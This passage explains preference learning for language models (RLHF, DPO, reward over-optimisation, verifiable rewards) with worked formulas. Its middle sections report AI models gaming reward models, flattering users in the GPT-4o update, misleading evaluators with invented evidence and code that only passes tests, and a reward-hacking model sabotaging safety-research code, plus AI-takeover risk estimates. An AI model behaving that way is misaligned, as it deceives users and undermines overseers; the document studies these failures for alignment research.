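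Because the formula compares whole routes, the maximum-entropy model gives three equally good routes a probability of one third each, even if two of them share their first road. A model that treats each junction as a separate choice would give 50% to the route that starts on its own road and 25% to each of the other two.

Ziebart and colleagues tested several models on 7,403 trips held out of training. The maximum-entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The junction-by-junction model reached 77.3%, a margin method 75.3%, and predicting the fastest route 72.4%. The improvement over the fastest route suggests that the drivers cared about more than time, though time alone explained most of what they did.

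People chose the 22 features. None of them described potholes, so if drivers avoided a street because of its potholes, the model would have had to attribute this to another feature, such as the number of lanes.

Inverse reinforcement learning also requires someone who can do the task, at least roughly, which rules it out for the one-legged robot's backflip.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

To compare two attempts, a person only has to tell which is better. Christiano and colleagues, whose team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, turned such judgements into a reward with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published in 1952. If the reward model gives attempt A a reward of r(A) and attempt B a reward of r(B), then

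P(a person prefers A) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is the taxi formula applied to two options instead of every route on the map. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) draw the same connection in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. The calculation for a demonstration needs a complete list of options, because it treats the demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have done, while the calculation for a comparison needs only the two options compared.

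The reward model learns by ordinary supervised learning. The person's choice is the label, and the loss is cross-entropy.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Predicted chance that a person prefers A | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

If people pick A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the average loss is lowest when A's score is 1 higher than B's. If they prefer B to C by the same proportion, the model predicts that 88% would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared those two. Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

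The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both changes no prediction, so the data cannot determine whether an attempt deserves a reward of 1 or 11. Christiano and colleagues therefore shifted their rewards to average zero.

The formula makes an assumption about human error. Zeng and colleagues derive it by supposing that a person perceives each option's true reward plus some random noise, and picks whichever seems higher. Mistakes are then common in close calls and almost vanish when the gap is large. Real people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person had answered at random:

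P = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

With this correction, one mistake at a gap of 5 produces a loss of 2.9 instead of 5.0, so it distorts the reward less. The formula still doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from individual uncertainty. A 73% preference for A gives a gap of 1 whether everyone slightly prefers A or about a quarter of people firmly prefer B and the rest firmly prefer A.

### Learning from short clips

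Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in a simulation or game, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips from the policy's behaviour, and a person marks the better one. The person can also call a tie, or skip a pair that is impossible to compare.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

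The reward model gives a reward to each moment of a clip and adds these up, so it can also score moments that nobody has judged. As a result, people only had to give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, which took them between 30 minutes and five hours per task. The paper estimates that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

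Most of the experiments used tasks that already had a written reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure the result. They also had to remove subtler clues about the task. For example, many simulations stop when the robot falls over, and an agent can learn something about its task from this alone.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Agents trained on 1,400 of the program's comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers think this happened because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later, much as good reward shaping does. In a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, agents trained on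 people's comparisons did better than those trained on the program's, apparently because people were told to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The true reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but it was less useful.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random seldom passes another car, so it has little to learn from. People favoured any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their comparisons did better than one trained on the true score with a comparable algorithm. In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Agents for Space Invaders and Breakout improved but did not match agents trained on the true score, even when the program made the comparisons. The researchers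 did only one run per task with human comparisons, so small differences between the results from people and from the program mean little.

The backflip had no written reward to measure it against, so the researchers judged it by watching. They also taught two other new behaviours. A robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars after about 1,300.

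The three processes have to run together. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless volleys. The early clips showed a beginner's play, and a reward model fitted to them captured only part of the goal. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no one had judged.

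Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons rather than scores, mainly because people gave comparisons more consistently. To test the two methods without human error, they also fitted the reward model to true reward totals instead of comparisons. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that totals were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

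### From clips to text

For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next token. The copied layers already encode a good deal about language before training on comparisons begins.

An early test by OpenAI showed that an objective can be learned from little preference data, and that the raters' habits become part of it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), people chose the best of four continuations of a story. Raters preferred the continuations from a model trained on 5,000 such choices to the original model's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful writing and 86% when it was vivid description.

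The method worked less well for summaries. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred its summaries of news articles to human-written ones 84% of the time, but they preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's summaries. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters also used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. The reward model fitted the raters' choices, which didn't match what the researchers wanted.

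In its next attempt, the same laboratory guided its raters much more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

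People preferred the resulting model's summaries 61% of the time over those written by the posts' authors. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the authors' summaries. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which accounts for part of their advantage. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. The feedback took thousands of hours of raters' time, and the team could not afford to collect an equal amount of high-quality demonstrations. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from using comparisons and how much came from the extra human effort.

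The reward model detected errors that word-counting scores such as ROUGE can miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves most of the words in place, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. ROUGE matched raters' preferences in 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained by imitation, but in only about 50% for the model trained on feedback, which is no better than chance. The reward models matched raters' preferences in 62% of comparisons for that model. However, they were biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

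### Following instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from one task to nearly anything a customer might type. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained on next-token prediction, and called the result InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and supervised learning fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
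2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 or so prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Ranking nine answers takes less work than it may seem to be worth, since it yields 36 pairs.
3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The reward model scored the answers, and PPO adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

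Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. In tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

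Part of this improvement came from fine-tuning on the contractors' own answers, which had already produced a better model than GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Training on the reward model improved it further. A second group of raters, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as strongly as the first. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of raters they had learned from 72% of the time and those of other raters 70% of the time. The contractors themselves agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, so the reward models had little room to improve.

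The instructions to the raters also shaped the objective. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with aims such as avoiding harm. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what they really cared about. The reward model therefore learned from a somewhat different standard from the one used to judge the result.

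### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those people have compared, which is why the RLHF objective includes a penalty for distance from the reference model, the model the policy started as. For an answer y, the reward in training becomes

R(y) = r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here r(y) is the reward model's score, π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model, or reference model, gives it. Suppose the reference model gives an answer 1% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time. The ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is about 0.39. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the policy's distance from the reference model.

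Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single type of answer and keeps its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. When the penalty was too weak, their summaries got worse while the predicted score kept rising, which is over-optimisation. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, raters judged only whether a story's continuation was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty also kept it coherent and on topic, so part of the goal was still written by hand.

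The penalty also makes it possible to write down the ideal policy, the one that scores highest on R overall:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is the starting model with its probabilities reweighted. If a prompt has two possible answers, and the better one scores 2 points more but has a probability of 1% under the starting model, its ideal probability is about 7% with β at 1, about 36% with β at 0.5, and practically 100% with β at 0.1. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

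Training on the reward model had made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 at some standard language tests, so Ouyang and colleagues added another term to the objective for the original next-token prediction task. The full objective therefore had two hand-written terms alongside the learned one.

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF with PPO is laborious, because it involves several networks and the policy has to keep writing new answers during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same comparisons without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, follows from the formula for the ideal policy:

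1. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the ideal policy: r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.
2. Z is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is too expensive. But it is the same for all answers to one prompt.
3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two rewards. In r(A) − r(B), the two copies of β ln Z cancel.
4. What remains contains only probabilities that the two language models can compute. Replacing the ideal policy with the one in training gives

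P(a person prefers A) = σ(β ln(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

5. The loss is −ln of the probability that this formula gives to the person's actual choice. Gradient descent can lower it directly.

Suppose the policy has doubled A's probability since training began and halved B's. With β at 1, the formula predicts that 80% of people prefer A. If the person picked A, the loss is 0.22 and the next update is small. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.61, and the update raises B's probability and lowers A's with four times the weight. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, because a simpler version that weighted every pair equally could make the model's text degenerate.

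The drift penalty is still present, and β sets its strength. With β at 0.1, the same doubling and halving predicts a preference of only 53%. To predict 73%, the policy would have to change the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from its starting point before it fits the comparisons.

DPO still learns an objective in one sense, as its paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", suggests. After training, anyone can compute β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for a new answer and use it as a reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form can represent any reward that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from a constant for each prompt. That constant affects neither people's predicted choices nor the ideal policy.

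Like other supervised learning, DPO lowers a loss that people wrote, calculated on a fixed set of human labels, rather than raising its implied reward. RLHF uses its reward model as the objective for answers that no person has seen, but DPO never uses its implied reward in this way. DPO is therefore better described as learning people's preferences under a designed objective than as learning its objective.

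This difference can affect the result, even though both methods have the same optimal policy in theory. An RLHF policy can get a high score for an answer better than any in the data, and it can train on prompts without labels, as InstructGPT did. DPO trains only on the existing preference pairs, but it also gives the policy no reward model to exploit during training.

In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, DPO did at least as well as PPO. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to compare each method's summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. When people compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries were rated better than human-written ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time.

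Another test used film reviews, with a program that detects positive sentiment as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same amount of drift, even when PPO trained on the true reward. PPO had the right objective in that case, so its problem was optimisation, and better tuning might have closed the gap. The models also had at most 6 billion parameters, and for dialogue the researchers could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat Pythia-2.8B, a language model with no preference training. The results are good evidence that DPO is easier to get working, but weaker evidence that it is better when both methods are done well. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise describes DPO as simpler to implement and more stable to train.

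### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

Preference training is still a normal stage in making a chatbot. Zeng and colleagues' tutorial, dated October 2026, lists supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO as the standard techniques for aligning a language model with what people want. It describes the usual order as pretraining, fine-tuning on demonstrations, then training on preferences. Ouyang and colleagues used the same order in 2022, but a language model can now make some of the comparisons instead of a person.

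Developers use preference learning for tasks like the tutorial's example, in which a student asks how to reply to a professor about a late assignment. The preferred answer suggests apologising, explaining and promising a new date, while the rejected one suggests just saying that the student was busy. Nobody has a formula for the right tone, but most people would pick the same answer. For mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result, developers have turned to other rewards.

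## What goes wrong when a system optimises a learned objective?

Developers fit a reward model to judgements of one set of answers, then use it to train a policy that produces different ones. The reward model can therefore do well on held-out comparisons and still train the policy towards worse answers.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their reasons before picking the better of two answers. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on three standard tests of agreement with known preferences. The paper then used each model to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on separate tests of science, programming and following instructions, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

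Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct verdicts reached for bad reasons. In their example, a user froze during a presentation, and the better of two replies is sympathetic and also happens to use bullet points. A reward model that scores this reply higher because of its bullet points is right about which reply is better, but a policy trained on its verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. On one test, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Two models are too few to prove that the reasons caused the collapse, but they do show that equally accurate reward models can lead to different results.

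Even rare errors in a reward model matter, because training favours whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model correctly scores 990 of a prompt's 1,000 possible answers, on a scale from 0 to 5, but gives the other ten, which are all terrible, an 8. It will rank at least 98% of randomly chosen pairs correctly, but the ten terrible answers will score highest.

Accuracy tests are still useful. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that scores on its test strongly predict how well a reward model can pick the best of several answers. For RLHF, results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same family of language models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy may be misleading when the test answers differ substantially from those the policy currently produces.

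### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues had seen it in their summaries, but measuring it in detail would have taken a huge number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a model in place of people:

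1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT project, stood in for the human raters. Its score, called the gold reward, counted as the truth.
2. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one with the higher gold reward.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. These were the proxies.
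4. They optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the program keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold reward well:

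best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The number α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula gives:

| Distance d | Gold reward, d(1 − 0.1d) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gold reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5. It falls back to zero when d is 10, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from. With the reinforcement learning formula, the gold reward falls more gradually, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak instead of twice.

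The values in the table are invented, and best-of-n sampling does not reach nearly such large values of d in practice. Even n = 60,000 gives a d of only about 3.2. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the policy could move further before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. The experiments covered only two policy sizes. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance.

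Random error in the proxy cannot explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy's score is a gain in true reward. Further training is then less useful than it looks, but it never lowers the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from familiar answers. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

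The experiment has two main limits. The gold and proxy rewards came from similar models, which may share faults that people don't have. The experiment also treated the gold model's labels as the truth, so the results leave out any harm from human raters' mistakes.

### Later results

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over this 500-fold range, that square root rises by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but a straight line fitted badly. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise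 to reverse a third of the labels.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a conventional reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using a small language model to grade each answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria). Every 20 steps, a stronger language model graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. Leaving out a random part of each rubric at every step reduced the decline. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with full rubrics, but 16.4 points when the researchers left out about half of the criteria.

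DPO also has this problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes studies in which DPO's implied reward departed from what people wanted once the policy had moved far from its starting point.

A rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other possible patterns, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. For instance, optimising a proxy that scores every answer exactly 3 points too high does no harm, because the proxy still ranks the answers correctly.

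### Raters who misjudge

A reward model that predicted its raters' judgements perfectly would still reproduce their mistakes. People tend to approve of flawed answers when they are confident, long or agreeable. When a model affirms a user's false belief, this is called sycophancy.

A small bias in the raters can become a large one in the policy. Suppose that when a user states a false belief, raters prefer an answer that agrees over one that corrects it 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.5. If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and nothing else affects the reward, the ideal policy under the RLHF objective agrees 41% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy increases under weak optimisation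 if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can increase it even if correcting answers have the higher average.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgements of a model's outputs. The model answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check each answer and ten minutes to check each program. After RLHF, the share of outputs they approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely changed. With a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65%.

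The models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed every test the evaluators thought of. For programming, the reward in training was a simple rule, passing the two easiest tests, rather than a learned model. The researchers chose this rule to imitate how people check code. The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, but commercial raters work under time pressure too.

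### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, and a user may like a flattering answer at the time but regret following it a month later.

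OpenAI launched the new model after its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault in that reward.

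The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The company later added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics looked good.

The case shows that a fault of this kind can reach a product with 500 million weekly users. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, the update combined several changes, and the company did not publish separate results for each one.

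Collecting more judgements of the same kind would not correct a bias that the raters share. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward when a model agrees with a false belief, by just enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. This requires a way to identify false beliefs and agreement with them, which is easier for arithmetic than for politics.

### A wrong model of how people choose

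A system can learn the wrong reward even when raters judge well, because every method of learning a reward assumes something about how people's choices relate to what they want. The Bradley-Terry formula, for example, treats people's mistakes as random.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies a different assumption, about whether people are trying to teach. A robot watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Someone who is just walking would choose the grass half the time if it were allowed, so seeing the person on the pavement should lower the robot's estimate of the chance that grass is allowed from one half to one third. Someone who wanted to teach the robot that grass was allowed would deliberately walk on it. A robot that assumes it is being taught will conclude that grass is forbidden, which is far too strong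 a conclusion if the person was only going for a walk.

Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer to assume that people are not teaching, because wrongly assuming this never gives a worse result than wrongly assuming that they are. They then tested the two assumptions on demonstrations by 60 people, who moved across coloured tiles, some of which carried a points penalty. Some people knew that a learner would see their demonstration. Even for this group, the program that assumed teaching did no better than the one that didn't, possibly because people differ in how much they teach.

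The researchers also tried estimating how much each person was teaching, but this did not help. A model that predicts people's behaviour better can still lead to worse conclusions about what they want. The same problem could affect comparisons of text. A rater who wants to teach a chatbot not to flatter might reject the better of two answers because of one flattering phrase, and the Bradley-Terry formula would treat this as a judgement that the whole answer was worse.

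The evidence here favours simple assumptions that do limited damage when they are wrong, but it comes from small grid worlds. One assumption is also unlikely to suit every group of raters.

### A reward model that generalises badly

The third source of error is the reward model itself. Even if its raters are right and its assumptions about them are reasonable, it still has to predict how they would judge answers unlike any they have seen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

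**Drift penalties.** In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping training early. At any distance from that model, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty limited how far the gold reward fell but did not raise its peak. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Developers also have to choose the strength of the penalty without seeing the true reward. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so that doubling the data would raise the limit by only about 0.7.

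**Fresh comparisons.** Developers can collect new judgements of the current policy's answers and refit the reward model, as Christiano and colleagues did with their simulated robots. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated this process for four rounds with small language models, using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. After one round, optimising the policy far enough made it worse than the starting model. After four, its gold reward stayed positive even when it had moved far from the starting model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation always remained.

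The best approach was to keep the comparisons from every round and restart the policy from the original model each time. When training continued from an over-optimised policy, the policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. But restarting repeats work and limits how far the policy can improve.

**Ensembles.** Reward models trained separately may give similar scores to familiar answers and different scores to strange ones. A developer can use the lowest score, so that an answer must score well on all of them. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the reward models from successive rounds was not significantly better than using the latest one. With larger reward models, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked better and came close to the results of keeping all the data. An ensemble offers little protection against a fault that all its members share, such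 as a preference for long answers learned from the same raters.

**Hypothetical behaviour.** A developer can also look for the reward model's mistakes before training a policy on it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, used a learned simulation to invent behaviour and asked a user to label it. The program looked for four kinds of behaviour:

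- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed
- behaviour with the highest predicted reward, to expose reward hacking
- behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, to find out what was unsafe without doing it
- behaviour unlike anything already labelled

In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model recognised every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. However, the "users" were programs that always gave the right label. The method also needs a simulation good enough to produce behaviour that a person can understand and judge.

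### When the reward is right and the goal is wrong

Even a perfect reward would not guarantee that a trained model pursued the intended goal. This problem is called goal misgeneralisation, and the maze program that headed for green instead of the exit is an example of it.

Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The agent needed training levels with the coin in other places, because better scoring of the same levels would not have separated the two goals.

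Anthropic reported a different kind of unwanted generalisation in November 2025. Its researchers taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where the cheats earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in other situations in ways the faulty reward had not encouraged, including by trying to sabotage code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated.

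Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning rewards from comparisons, considers such problems extremely dangerous. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*), meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and no person could stop them. He put the risk for the following year alone at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's makers, spoke at the same event, and *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) calls both men's messages about alignment chilling.

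In an interview summarised in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligent system under control. These estimates are his personal judgement, and nobody could calculate them from the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

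Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, rate the danger much lower in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks they discuss. One of their arguments is that a system that badly misunderstood its goals would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

The GPT-4o update gives some support to both views. OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days, but the model had already passed the tests meant to catch such problems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on early failures being visible. Wen and colleagues' experiment gives a small example of failures that were not visible, because it produced incorrect programs that passed every test their evaluators wrote.

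## Why did training for reasoning go back to rewards written by hand?

Reward models misjudge some answers, and long training tends to push a model toward the answers they overrate. In mathematics and programming, a fixed program can replace the reward model by checking whether a final answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. A reward from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

Verifiable rewards drew wide attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe its training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which appeared in *Nature* that September.

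### Training on right and wrong answers

The team first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero. They took a language model that had learned only next-token prediction, skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers, and went straight to reinforcement learning. The reward was the sum of two rules with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For a mathematics problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, and the accuracy rule compared it with the known answer. For a programming problem, the rule ran the model's code against tests. The format rule checked that the model had separated its reasoning from its answer, but the content of the reasoning had no effect on the reward.

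The answer key contained only the final result, so the model had to work out the steps itself, whereas supervised learning would have given it worked solutions to copy. Guo and colleagues suspected that human solutions would limit the model. The longer version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that people often leave out the steps in which they reconsider and check their work.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Training did not directly reward length or second thoughts, so presumably both increased because answers that had them were more often correct.

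The model learned to reason partly from its original training text, which included a great deal of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this text helped the model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones. The text ran to July 2024, after that year's AIME, and the team's filter could not catch reworded copies of the problems, so the model may have seen some of them in training. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held later in 2024, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, so memorised problems are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

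### Group-relative scoring

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO. After subtracting the average reward for a group of answers to the same question, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards in the group vary:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

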